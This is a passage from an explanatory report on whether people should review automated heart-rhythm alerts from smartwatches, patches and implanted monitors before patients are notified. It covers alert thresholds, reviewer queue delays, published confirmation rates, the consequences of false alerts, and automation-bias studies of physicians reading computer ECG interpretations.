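*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces this idea to a 1975 paper by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer about when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. According to the malaria paper, the idea applies equally to telling a patient about a diagnosis or referring the patient elsewhere. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

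For sustained ventricular tachycardia, a true alert may save a life. If that benefit is 50 times the harm of a false alert, *p\** is about 2%. For new atrial fibrillation in someone who feels well, a true alert may lead to treatment that prevents a stroke, while a false one may lead to worry, further tests and perhaps a drug that causes bleeding. If the benefit and harm are equal, *p\** is 50%. For a brief supraventricular tachycardia that has already stopped, an immediate alert has little benefit. If the harm of a false alert is four times the benefit of a true one, *p\** is 80%. These ratios are invented, and reasonable people would choose others. The threshold for atrial fibrillation should also be lower for patients at higher risk of stroke.

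The threshold also depends on what the alert triggers. A technician's phone call to ask how the patient feels does little harm if the alert is false, so it needs less certainty than sending an ambulance.

In the worked example, an unread flag has a 28.6% chance of being true and an approved one has a 79% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the service should send approved flags but not unread ones. With a threshold of 80%, even approved flags fall just short, and the finding can wait for the routine report. With a threshold of 2%, unread flags are far above the threshold, and review mainly adds delay. Review even does slightly more harm than good, because the flags the reviewer rejects still have about a 2.2% chance of being true, which is enough to justify sending them.

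The threshold also determines whether it is worse to approve a flag unread or to dismiss it unread. Approving does less harm if *p\** is below 28.6% and more if it is above. A tired reviewer should therefore lean towards approving flags for possible ventricular tachycardia, but not those for possible supraventricular tachycardia.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease when a further test is available. The physician should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Human review can serve as the further test. If the reviewer is as accurate as in the example and benefit and harm are equal, flags with between about a 10% and a 95% chance of being true are worth reviewing. The service could discard less likely flags and release more likely ones without review.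 This calculation leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time, which would narrow the range. It also requires the software to give probabilities that match how often its flags turn out to be true.

### Reviewer time and delay

At two minutes each, the 686 flags take about 23 hours to read, and the reviewer spends 16 of those hours on false alerts. In the healthier group, the flags take about 17 hours to read, but the reviewer spends 53 minutes per true flag, compared with seven in the first group.

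If the 686 flags arrive over a single day and one reviewer is always on duty, that reviewer spends 95% of the day reading. The spare 5% is enough to get through the work, but not to do it promptly, since flags arrive unevenly and a burst of them takes a long time to clear. For the simplest queue with one reviewer,

mean time in system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

Time in the system runs from a flag's arrival in the queue to the reviewer's decision. Service time is the average time to read a flag, and utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time spent reading. The formula follows from the average number of flags ahead of a new one, which is utilisation / (1 − utilisation), or 19 flags at 95% utilisation. At two minutes per flag, the reviewer needs an average of 40 minutes to read those 19 and the new one.

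| Utilisation | Flags per hour | Mean time in system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 24 | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 27 | 20 minutes |
| 95% | 28.5 | 40 minutes |

Going from 27 to 28.5 flags an hour doubles the delay. A manager who sees reviewers still keeping up may not realise how close they are to falling far behind.

The formula assumes that flags arrive at random at a constant average rate, that reading times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and that one reviewer reads the flags in order of arrival without breaks. It gives the long-run average delay, which the queue may never reach during a busy evening. If every strip took exactly two minutes to read, the delay at 95% utilisation would be 21 minutes instead of 40. But when a patch reconnects after hours out of range and sends all its stored strips together, the queue grows longer than the formula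 predicts.

Evidence on whether such models work in practice comes from radiology. FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) start from the same simple queue in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* and find that software that moves urgent scans forward saves the most time where radiologists are few and busy. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) tested a more detailed model against 11,252 chest scans from a US academic hospital, where software prioritised suspected blood clots in the lungs. Scan arrivals closely matched the model's assumption. Reading times matched well for most scans but less well for those with clots. The model predicted that reports on scans with clots would come 29.6 minutes sooner during working hours, and they came 22.2 minutes sooner. Outside working hours,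 both savings were under three minutes.

This is encouraging, but the prediction assumed three radiologists, and the department usually had three or four. With four, the predicted saving during working hours would have been close to zero. A monitoring centre that wants to forecast its delays therefore needs to know exactly how many reviewers are reading strips at any moment, which the staff rota may not show.

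Reading urgent flags first gets them reviewed sooner but doesn't reduce the total work. If a tenth of the flags are labelled urgent and the reviewer interrupts other reading to deal with them, then at 95% utilisation the urgent flags take about two minutes on average and the rest about 44. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), which models several priority labels in one radiology queue, likewise finds that patients whose condition no device flags can wait longer.

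A stricter alert threshold reduces the reviewer's work. Suppose the software's sensitivity falls to 95% while its specificity rises to 98%. It then raises 386 flags instead of 686, the reviewer is busy 54% of the time, and the average delay falls from about 42 minutes to four. After review, the service releases about 181 true alerts instead of 186. Losing five or six true alerts may well be worth it if the others arrive more than half an hour sooner. Whether this trade is possible in practice depends on the product. The AI model that Johnson and colleagues tested instead accepts more false findings in exchange for very high sensitivity.

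Delay matters for accuracy because a true alert that arrives too late is as useless as a missed one. Suppose a flag needs a decision within 15 minutes of joining the queue. In the simple queue, a reviewer who is busy half the time meets that deadline for 98% of flags, but one who is busy 95% of the time meets it for only 31%. Multiplying these percentages by the overall sensitivity of 93.1% gives an end-to-end sensitivity of 91% for the less busy reviewer and 29% for the busier one, before counting transmission delays or unanswered phone calls.

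## How often alerts are confirmed, and what false ones lead to

In the worked example, 28.6% of the software's unreviewed flags were correct. Published figures for real devices range from 1% to 98%. They differ partly because some software is better, but also because studies covered different heart rhythms and patients, and investigators chose to count different things.

None of these figures comes from physicians approving alerts before patients heard about them. In the watch studies, the wearer received the alert first and cardiologists read a separate ECG later. In the studies of implanted monitors, physicians or software judged stored alerts for research.

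### Watch notifications

The largest studies of optical watch alerts are several years old. The Apple Heart Study appeared in 2019. Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues reported the Fitbit Heart Study, which used nearly the same procedure, in *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (2022). After the watch alerted its wearer to an irregular pulse, the wearer booked a video visit with a study physician, and the investigators mailed an ECG patch to wear for up to a week. At the Fitbit visit, the physician asked about symptoms and medical history and checked eligibility, but did not decide whether the alert was right. Technicians and a cardiologist looked for atrial fibrillation after the patch came back.

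In the Apple and Fitbit studies, almost four in five people who received an alert dropped out before returning a usable patch. Of the 2,161 Apple participants who received an alert, 945 completed the visit, 658 received a patch and 450 returned one for analysis, according to the physician Joshua Moss. In the Fitbit study, 4,728 people received an alert, 1,671 completed the visit and 1,057 returned a usable patch. A Huawei study described in the review *Wearable health monitoring* kept a larger share of its participants, with 262 of 424 seeing a health provider.

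| Watch | Share with atrial fibrillation | People counted | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 34% | The 450 who returned a patch (21% of those notified) | The patch ECG, from a later week |
| Apple | 84% | Those who received another notification while wearing the patch | The patch ECG at the time of that notification |
| Fitbit | 7% | All 4,728 who received a notification | The patch ECG, counting everyone without one as free of atrial fibrillation |
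| Fitbit | 32% | The 1,057 who returned a usable patch (22% of those notified) | The patch ECG, from a later week |
| Fitbit | 92% | The 241 with another alert while wearing the patch | The patch ECG at the time of the alert, counting unreadable tracings as false alerts |
| Fitbit | 98% | The 225 of those 241 whose tracings the cardiologist could read | The patch ECG at the time of the alert |
| Huawei | 87% | The 262 who saw a health provider (62% of those notified) | The provider's diagnosis |

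The Apple study figures come from Medicom (2020), a publisher of conference reports. Lubitz and colleagues report the 32% and 98% for Fitbit, and the other two Fitbit percentages can be calculated from their counts.

The 7% is a minimum, since some of the people who dropped out surely had atrial fibrillation. The 32% also understates the accuracy of the alerts, because atrial fibrillation often comes and goes and the patch recorded a different week from the alert. Half the participants put the patch on more than 18 days after the alert. Among those whose patch showed atrial fibrillation, the median share of time spent in it was 7%.

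Comparing an alert with the ECG from the same minutes avoids that problem, but it can only include people who had a second alert while wearing the patch. They tended to have more atrial fibrillation than the others, so they were probably easier cases. The published 98% also excludes 16 people whose tracings the cardiologist could not read. The relevant range is 92% to 98% for a reviewer who wants to know whether the rhythm was abnormal at the time of the alert. A physician who orders a week of monitoring three weeks after the alert can expect a confirmation rate closer to 32%.

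The dropouts could have biased these results in either direction. The Fitbit participants who completed the visit were slightly younger and had fewer heart problems than those who did not, which would make atrial fibrillation less common among them. But people with palpitations may have been keener to follow up, which would make it more common. Some dropouts still received care. In a later survey, the most common reason people gave for skipping the visit was that they had talked to their own doctor instead.

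Fitbit's high PPV came with missed cases. The algorithm requires at least 30 minutes of irregular pulse while the wearer is still, and it raised an alert for only 67.6% of the people whose patch showed atrial fibrillation. Of the 340 people with the disorder, 75 had it only while awake, when movement reduces the watch's usable signal.

In the Apple study's closing survey, nearly nine in ten of the people who reported a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation had never received an alert from the watch. According to MedTech Dive, 404 of the 929 respondents who had received an alert reported a new diagnosis, as did 3,070 of the 293,015 who had not. These figures don't measure the watch's sensitivity, because people reported their own diagnoses and may not have been wearing the watch during an episode.

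### Recordings that the software cannot classify

More recent studies have mostly tested ECGs that wearers record on purpose. In *Diagnostic performance of single-lead electrocardiograms from the Apple watch and CART ring* (2025), Briosa e Gala, Sharp and colleagues compared an Apple Watch and a Korean ECG ring with a simultaneous twelve-lead ECG. All 483 patients had cardiovascular disease, and 40% were in atrial fibrillation at the time. Two cardiologists read every tracing, and a third settled disagreements. Each patient needed only one session, so dropout was not a problem.

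The watch could not classify 20.1% of its recordings, compared with 1.9% for the ring. About a quarter of the watch's unclassified recordings had a heart rate outside the range its software accepts, which was 50 to 120 beats per minute. The treatment of these recordings changes the watch's accuracy for atrial fibrillation a great deal:

| Who read the Apple Watch tracing | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
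|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with unclassified recordings counted as errors | 69.1% | 72.6% | 62.9% |
| Software, with unclassified recordings left out | 84.8% | 91.7% | 87.6% |
| Cardiologists, all recordings | 95.4% | 89.6% | 86.0% |

The cardiologists found much more atrial fibrillation than the software did, mainly in recordings where the software had missed it or given no definite result. Their positive predictive value was no better than that of the software's definite results. An approval step that shows reviewers only the tracings labelled "atrial fibrillation" would lose most of the cardiologists' advantage, so a service should also send them the inconclusive ones.

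However, cardiologists identified the correct rhythm in only 74 of the watch's 97 inconclusive recordings. The 95% that Stump and colleagues cite is the share of inconclusive tracings that cardiologists could read, whether or not they read them correctly. Briosa e Gala and colleagues also found that physicians with only one lead were unreliable at identifying rhythms other than atrial fibrillation and sinus rhythm.

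The study behind PulseAI's claim of 92% fewer inconclusive results is *Accounting for inconclusive results and repeated testing*, which appeared online in *Heart Rhythm* in November 2025 and lists PulseAI as a funder. At a teaching hospital in Ireland, the investigators ran Apple's software and PulseAI's on the same Apple Watch recordings from 296 participants. They then calculated accuracy in three ways:

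| Treatment of inconclusive results | Apple: sensitivity / specificity | PulseAI: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 96.1% / 97.9% | – |
| Counted as wrong | 78.1% / 81.0% | 98.4% / 96.1% |
| Up to three attempts allowed | 92.2% / 91.0% | 98.4% / 96.6% |

The drop in Apple's figures between the first two rows implies that about 18% of its results were inconclusive. A 92% reduction would leave between 1% and 2% inconclusive. PulseAI's new labels must also have been mostly right, because its sensitivity and specificity could not be so high otherwise. This largely resolves the concern that the software might replace inconclusive results with definite but wrong ones, at least for atrial fibrillation in this one hospital.

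Much of the improvement doesn't require new software. Letting people record an ECG up to three times raised the sensitivity of Apple's algorithm from 78.1% to 92.2%. A service could ask the wearer to repeat an inconclusive recording before sending it to a reviewer, if the wearer feels well enough to wait.

### Alerts from implanted monitors

*Accuracy of implantable loop recorders*, published by Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues in February 2026, is the most detailed recent comparison of alerts from implanted monitors. Trained physicians independently judged all 25,826 alerts from a random sample of 1,140 patients, drawn from a database covering 25 centres and four manufacturers. The share of alerts that were correct (the PPV) was 73% for Boston Scientific, 56% for Medtronic, 51% for Abbott and 23% for Biotronik, even though the manufacturers had already added AI or other software to reduce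 false alerts.

The differences between rhythms were even larger. Boston Scientific's alerts for a slow heartbeat were right 96% of the time, and Medtronic's 36%. For pauses, the PPV was 70% for Boston Scientific but only 1% for Abbott. Most of Abbott's false pauses came from undersensing, in which the device misses real beats and records a gap. Extra beats accounted for about three quarters of Biotronik's false alerts for atrial fibrillation and related fast atrial rhythms.

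The alerts date from January 2022 to March 2023, so the manufacturers may have improved their software since. The study gives no figures for events that the devices missed.

A few patients probably produced a large share of the alerts, since the median was five per patient but the mean was about 23. The PPV of the alerts therefore depends heavily on those patients. *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* (2025) shows this effect in 135 patients with Abbott's Assert-IQ implant, who also wore a Holter monitor, a conventional portable ECG recorder, for about six days. Of the atrial fibrillation episodes the implant reported, 79.9% were real. The PPV averaged across patients was lower, at 69.1%, because patients with frequent atrial fibrillation contributed many true episodes to the first figure. A clinic needs the per-episode PPV to plan its workload, but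 the per-patient average is more useful to a physician about to phone a patient.

*A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* (2026) cites false-positive rates between 46% and 86% over one month of transmissions, depending on why patients had received the implant. Differences in prevalence between these groups probably explain much of that range.

These rates should not be applied directly to wearables. An implant picks up a small signal between two electrodes close together under the skin, and its undersensing errors have no exact counterpart in an optical watch. Watches and patches have their own problems with movement and poor skin contact. The patients also differ. Those in Kamsani and colleagues' sample had a median age of 69.5, and most had an implant because of a stroke, a faint or atrial fibrillation. Participants in the Fitbit study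 had a median age of 47 and were not supposed to have a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation.

The devices also follow different rules. An implant may report atrial fibrillation after two minutes, while Fitbit's algorithm requires 30. With so many differences, even the direction of the error is uncertain. The warning that devices of the same kind can differ threefold in PPV does carry over, so a clinic should ask for figures on the exact model and rhythm it plans to monitor.

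There are few published confirmation rates for alerts from patches and mobile telemetry, although the approval step is most established for these wearables. Johnson and colleagues' figures for ventricular tachycardia come closest, but they describe findings in whole recordings, not alerts sent during wear.

### What counts as a true alert

An alert can correctly detect an irregular pulse that isn't atrial fibrillation. If alerts to the 119 Apple participants with some other arrhythmia are counted as correct, the share confirmed by the patch rises from 34% to 60%. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the researchers had to contact 20 participants about urgent findings, including atrial fibrillation faster than 200 beats per minute in 18 of them and a pause of more than six seconds in one.

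Atrial flutter causes a similar problem. In the study by Briosa e Gala and colleagues, 62.5% of the recordings that the watch wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation showed atrial flutter or a related fast atrial rhythm. When the investigators counted any of these rhythms as a correct detection, the watch's specificity rose from 91.7% to 96.9%, with unclassified recordings excluded. Its sensitivity fell from 84.8% to 75.8% because the software often missed flutter with a regular beat. Flutter also raises the risk of stroke, so a reviewer who changes "fibrillation" to "flutter" has overridden the algorithm but should still pass on the alert.

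Confirmation rates also depend on who or what reviews the alerts. In *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions* (2025), AI software classified the fast rhythms and pauses reported by implanted monitors as real or false. The software's stated PPV was 90% to 95%, so roughly 5% to 10% of the arrhythmias it accepted were false. Calling these alerts "confirmed" would be misleading in a comparison with a study in which physicians read every tracing.

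Some recent reports count useful alerts instead of correct ones. Implicity (2026), a company that sells software for filtering alerts from implanted monitors, points to analyses in which many alerts were "non-actionable", meaning they required neither treatment nor urgent follow-up. A short, genuine episode of atrial fibrillation in someone who already takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, may be non-actionable without being false. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Analyses reveal why false positives persist in AI-equipped implantable cardiac monitors* quotes a complaint that inconsistent use of guideline definitions makes it harder for physicians to see which events matter. The complaint is fair, but Implicity has a commercial reason to prefer the broader "non-actionable" category, which makes the problem look bigger. A service should report both how many alerts are correct and how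 many are useful, and label each figure clearly.

### Visits, tests and prescriptions

The best direct record of what happens after a watch reading comes from the Mayo Clinic. For *Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse* (2020), Wyatt, Poole and colleagues searched the clinic's notes for "Apple Watch" in the four months after Apple released its pulse alert. They found 264 patients who had sought care after the watch showed an abnormal pulse. The notes explicitly mentioned an alert for only 41 of them, and some of the others may have just looked at their heart rate on the watch.

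Nearly three quarters of the 264 people had at least one test. A twelve-lead ECG was the most common (60%), followed by a portable monitor (39%), a chest X-ray (24%), blood tests (23%) and an ultrasound scan of the heart (23%). Blood tests and chest X-rays were much more common in emergency departments, where 30 of the 42 patients had blood tests and 26 had a chest X-ray. Fewer than one in five patients in primary care or cardiology had either.

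This testing led to a diagnosis that called for action in 30 patients (11.4%), including 13 with atrial fibrillation. Six of the 41 patients with a documented alert received such a diagnosis. Only one of the 15 patients who had an alert and no symptoms did.

Some of the 89% of readings may have been correct, because atrial fibrillation may have stopped before the appointment and the investigators followed some patients for only a short time. In addition, 22% of the patients already had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, so they might have learned nothing new from a correct reading. The FDA cleared the pulse alert only for people without that diagnosis, but Wasserlauf, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF*, note that people increasingly use such devices to manage atrial fibrillation they already know about. Two thirds of the Mayo patients had symptoms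 such as palpitations or dizziness, and many of them would have needed tests even without a watch.

Apple did not design the alert for children either. *Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* looked at young patients who had no arrhythmia and whose records described recreational use of the watch. A quarter of them had sought care mainly because of an alert about a fast or irregular heartbeat.

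A survey suggests that physicians usually order tests after an alert. Demkowicz, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Responses to Apple Watch-Detected Irregular Rhythm Alerts*, asked physicians at two US academic centres about imaginary 60-year-olds who felt well but had received alerts. The physicians chose at least one test in 191 of 192 cases, and 2.3 tests on average. They chose an ECG in 96% of cases, longer rhythm monitoring in 77% and an ultrasound scan of the heart in 33%. In a quarter of cases they were also likely to start a drug, most often aspirin, and in 9% they were likely to start an anticoagulant.

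Ordering ECGs is in line with the guidelines. The drug choices are more worrying because nobody had confirmed the rhythm, although some physicians may have meant to prescribe only after a positive test. The number of alerts and the patient's risk factors for stroke made little difference to most choices, which suggests that physicians were following a routine more than weighing the individual case. But only 95 of the 636 physicians invited completed the survey, and their answers may differ from what they do in a clinic.

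Nine respondents wrote that they would want to see the watch tracing if there was one. If the watch recorded an ECG, an approval step could give the treating physician that reading in advance and save some patients further tests. An optical pulse alert has no ECG to review, so the service would first have to ask the wearer to record one.

### Anxiety and the decision to seek care

False alerts can frighten people, but there is little evidence on how much. In Clinical Research News' *Smartwatch Could Reduce Fallout From False-Positive AFib Readouts* (2024), University of Michigan cardiologist Ghanbari describes frequent visits from anxious patients whose watches had wrongly indicated atrial fibrillation. He was arguing for a different device, and he sees only the patients who were worried enough to come in.

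*Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, a smaller study from Michigan, measured anxiety with a questionnaire. The researchers asked participants in a larger health study, who had received Apple Watches, to report any irregular heartbeat notifications. Of the 76 people they assessed, 34.2% had mild anxiety about the notifications and 7.9% had moderate anxiety. The average score indicated no anxiety disorder. Five of the 86 people in the final group turned out to have atrial fibrillation.

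Those results provide little evidence about watches in particular, because the blood-pressure monitor alone had raised the alert for 83% of the group and the watch alone for one person. Participants could also call a research team that was expecting their calls, which probably reassured them. Someone who gets an alert at home late on a Saturday may be more frightened, and Smith and Maisrikrod point out that such a person may have to choose between worrying until an appointment is available and going to an emergency department.

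Smith and Maisrikrod report that 57% of Apple Heart Study participants who received a notification contacted a health provider. Wyatt and colleagues add that providers recommended further tests to 36% of those who made contact, or about one in five of everyone notified. Alerts can therefore lead to unnecessary tests for some people while others who need follow-up get none. A human check before notification might reduce unnecessary tests, but it would improve follow-up only if the reviewer also arranged the next step.

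The extra visits and tests would be easier to justify if finding symptomless atrial fibrillation clearly prevented strokes. Anticoagulants prevent strokes in many people with atrial fibrillation, and Smith and Maisrikrod cite an economic analysis that extrapolated from ECG screening in pharmacies and estimated a cost of about $20,700 per stroke prevented, close to the average hospital cost of treating one. However, the analysis was hypothetical, and finding more atrial fibrillation does not guarantee fewer strokes. In the Danish LOOP trial, published in 2021, implanted monitors found about three times as much atrial fibrillation as usual care in older people at risk of stroke, but did not produce a statistically significant reduction in strokes. Demkowicz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no evidence that medical evaluation of irregular rhythms detected by watches reduces illness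 or death. A small benefit would justify a higher threshold for sending alerts, especially to young, healthy wearers.

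## What reviewers do when the computer reading is wrong

Hospital ECG machines have software that suggests a diagnosis, which a physician normally checks before the report becomes final. Hospitals have worked this way for decades, so most of the evidence on how physicians treat a wrong computer reading comes from them rather than from wearable monitoring. The hospital task is somewhat different, because the physician usually has twelve leads instead of one and also reads recordings that the software labeled normal.

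### Changes to automated reports

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's first report with the physician's final one for 159,630 ECGs from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. The 104 reviewing physicians changed 49,889 of the reports, or 31.3%.

Reviewers most often added "prolonged QT interval" (2,565 reports), a sign that the ventricles are slow to recover after each beat, followed by "electronic ventricular pacemaker" (1,826) and "sinus rhythm" (1,619). They most often deleted "inferior infarct" (1,925) and "anterior infarct" (1,371), which refer to heart muscle damaged by a heart attack, and then "sinus rhythm" (1,245).

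Physicians deleted the mention of an anterior infarct from 44.6% of the changed reports that originally had one. The share across all reports that mentioned one must be lower, because Chiu and colleagues counted terms only in reports that physicians had changed in some way. Physicians also deleted 28.3% of the abnormal rhythm terms in the changed reports, and this share must also be lower across all reports. These terms are the group closest to a wearable monitor's alerts, and physicians added more of them (6,589) than they deleted (4,971).

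Physicians changed reports more often when the heart rate was higher (an average of 86 beats per minute in changed reports and 80 in unchanged ones) or the QRS complex was wide. The time of day made little difference. Physicians changed 32.0% of reports on ECGs recorded outside normal hours and 30.4% of the rest, calculated from the study's counts.

Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. Chiu and colleagues describe this as an increasing trend, but the most senior physicians changed a much smaller share of reports than the middle group.

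The rate of changes also fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, after peaking at 47.6% in 2015–16. The hospital installed newer versions of the software during those years, which probably made fewer mistakes. But physicians may also have come to trust the software more, and the investigators could not account for staff turnover or changes in hospital practice, so the decline does not prove that the software improved.

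The 31.3% includes every report whose text the physician changed in any way, so it is not an error rate. Physicians typed their corrections freely, and rewording a finding without changing its meaning counted the same as removing a false heart attack diagnosis. The investigators excluded physicians who altered more than 95% of their reports, some of whom may have just preferred their own wording. They also limited each of the eight busiest physicians to a random 10,000 ECGs, and those eight still supplied half the sample. The hospital's overall rate could therefore be quite different.

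Measuring an error rate requires someone to re-read every tracing. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) did this for 526 patients and judged about 39% of the automatic readings wrong. Subtracting 31.3% from 39% would not give the share of errors that physicians miss, because the two studies covered different patients and used different definitions.

The 31.3% also doesn't prove that the physicians reviewed the reports carefully. They clearly read some of the tracings, because they deleted "anterior infarct" about nine times as readily as "sinus rhythm", which wouldn't happen if they made changes at random. But nobody can tell from the 109,741 unchanged reports whether the physician looked at the tracing.

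### Uncorrected diagnoses of atrial fibrillation

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) traced what happened to patients when physicians did not correct the computer's error. They reread 2,298 ECGs that the software had labelled as atrial fibrillation and found that 442 of the labels (19%) were wrong. They then searched the affected patients' medical records. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter in a Swedish primary health care setting* describes a similar search in one region of Sweden.

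| | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a computer diagnosis | 1,085 (atrial fibrillation) | 988 (atrial fibrillation or flutter) |
| Patients with a wrong diagnosis | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Wrong diagnoses that the physician did not correct | 92 (24% of 382) | 36 (40% of 89) |
| Patients who received inappropriate drugs | 39 | 12 |

The physicians in the first study caught the error in about three quarters of the affected patients. Of the 92 patients whose physician did not correct it, 90 had unnecessary tests and 39 received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart rhythm. The error also led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes, in 43 patients.

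The Swedish software was right more often, but the physicians corrected a smaller share of its mistakes. One possible reason is that people check reliable software less closely, as Bittencourt (2025) argues in *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* If new software makes half as many mistakes but reviewers accept twice the share of them, just as many get through. However, the Swedish physicians worked in primary care and the number of errors was small, so the comparison is only suggestive.

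Bittencourt also writes that physicians in a 2004 study, apparently the one by Bogun and colleagues, left more than two thirds of the misread tracings uncorrected, and that a third of the errors led to inappropriate drugs. Bogun and colleagues report much lower figures. In their paper, physicians left the error uncorrected in about a quarter of the misdiagnosed patients, and about a tenth of those misdiagnosed received inappropriate drugs.

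Neither search of the records could show why physicians left mistakes uncorrected. Some may have approved the label without looking at the tracing, some may have looked but deferred to the software, and others may have had a difficult ECG that they would have misread even without the label.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong readings

An experiment can separate these explanations better because the investigators know which computer readings are wrong and can also show the same ECG without a computer reading. Novotny, Bond and colleagues mention an early example in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation of the 12-lead Electrocardiogram*, apparently the experiment Tsai and colleagues published in 2003. Thirty residents (physicians in specialist training) read 23 ECGs with or without the computer's diagnosis, and the computer's wrong diagnoses significantly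 influenced their answers.

Novotny and colleagues ran a much larger experiment at a university hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic. They recruited 15 junior physicians training in cardiology and 15 training in other branches of internal medicine. Three experienced cardiologists agreed on the correct diagnosis for 100 twelve-lead ECGs, of which 23 showed life-threatening conditions. Each trainee then read all 100 on paper three times, with four weeks between rounds:

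- In one round, the ECG came with no computer diagnosis.
- In another, it came with a single diagnosis, which was deliberately wrong for half the ECGs. The trainee could confirm it or reject it and write another.
- In the last, it came with four diagnoses, one of them correct, and the trainee had to choose.

Half the trainees began with the unaided round and half with the single diagnosis. Nobody received any feedback until the end. The experiment produced 9,000 readings, which Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, appear to have analysed again, as does a conference talk from the same year, *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*. The results for the single diagnosis were as follows:

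| | Cardiology trainees | Other trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct computer diagnosis | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Agreed with a wrong computer diagnosis | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Read the ECG correctly when the computer was correct | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| Read the ECG correctly when the computer was wrong | 41.7% | 27.4% |

The first two rows come from Novotny and colleagues and the last two from the talk.

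Bond and colleagues write that a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy by 43.20% among the cardiology trainees and 58.95% among the others. These are the percentage-point gaps between the last two rows, so they compare wrong advice with correct advice. Wrong advice also lowered accuracy compared with no advice, but by less, because correct advice raised accuracy above the unaided level.

Many trainees who rejected a wrong diagnosis replaced it with another wrong one. The cardiology trainees rejected about 69% of the wrong diagnoses but read only about 42% of those ECGs correctly. Rejecting the wrong diagnosis is enough if the reviewer only has to stop a false alert, but if the reviewer also writes the finding that the physician will receive, the replacement diagnosis must be correct too.

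In the earlier worked example, the reviewer approved 95% of true flags and 10% of false ones, which gave the released alerts a PPV of 79%. If the reviewer instead agreed with true and false flags as often as the cardiology trainees agreed with correct and wrong diagnoses, the service would release about 176 true alerts and 150 false ones, for a PPV of 54%. With the other trainees' rates, the PPV would be 45%. These figures are only illustrative, because the trainees were choosing among many diagnoses on twelve-lead tracings, whereas a reviewer of wearable alerts mostly decides whether one suspected rhythm is present.

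The experiment may well understate the problem in some respects. The computer was wrong half the time, which gave the trainees good reason to distrust it, and reviewers who rarely see a mistake may be less watchful. The trainees also had as much time as they wanted. But the experiment may overstate the problem in other respects, because the trainees were inexperienced and had no information about the patient that might have helped them notice when a diagnosis made no sense.

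A wrong reading can also change what physicians do without changing how they read the ECG. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports an experiment in which 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine were shown one ECG and a short case history. The wrong computer reading did not affect how they interpreted the tracing, but 30% of those who saw it chose the more aggressive treatment, compared with 10% of those who did not. The experiment used only one ECG, so the size of the effect could be very different with others. Still, a monitoring service should check how urgently its reviewers respond to a mislabelled strip as well as whether they name the rhythm correctly.

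### Experience, training and explanations

Evidence from outside cardiology suggests that experience helps reviewers resist wrong computer readings, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a score for how suspicious each image looked and believed an AI had produced it. The first ten scores were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

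| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggested score was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted bad advice much better than the others, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later images, and the study did not use a real AI product, so the exact percentages should not be applied to clinical practice.

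In the Brno experiment, the cardiology trainees agreed with wrong diagnoses less often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It also compared junior physicians with each other, so its results are a poor guide to technicians who have read rhythm strips every day for ten years.

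Training people about AI does not seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, describes a trial that compared wrong and error-free advice from a large language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the physicians worked on six cases and could ignore, change or reject ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the investigators had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received only error-free suggestions.

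If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower. AI-Rx attributes the loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had the AI, so the trial measured the harm of wrong advice compared with correct advice. Both groups also had the training, so the trial shows that some harm remained after training, but not whether training reduced it.

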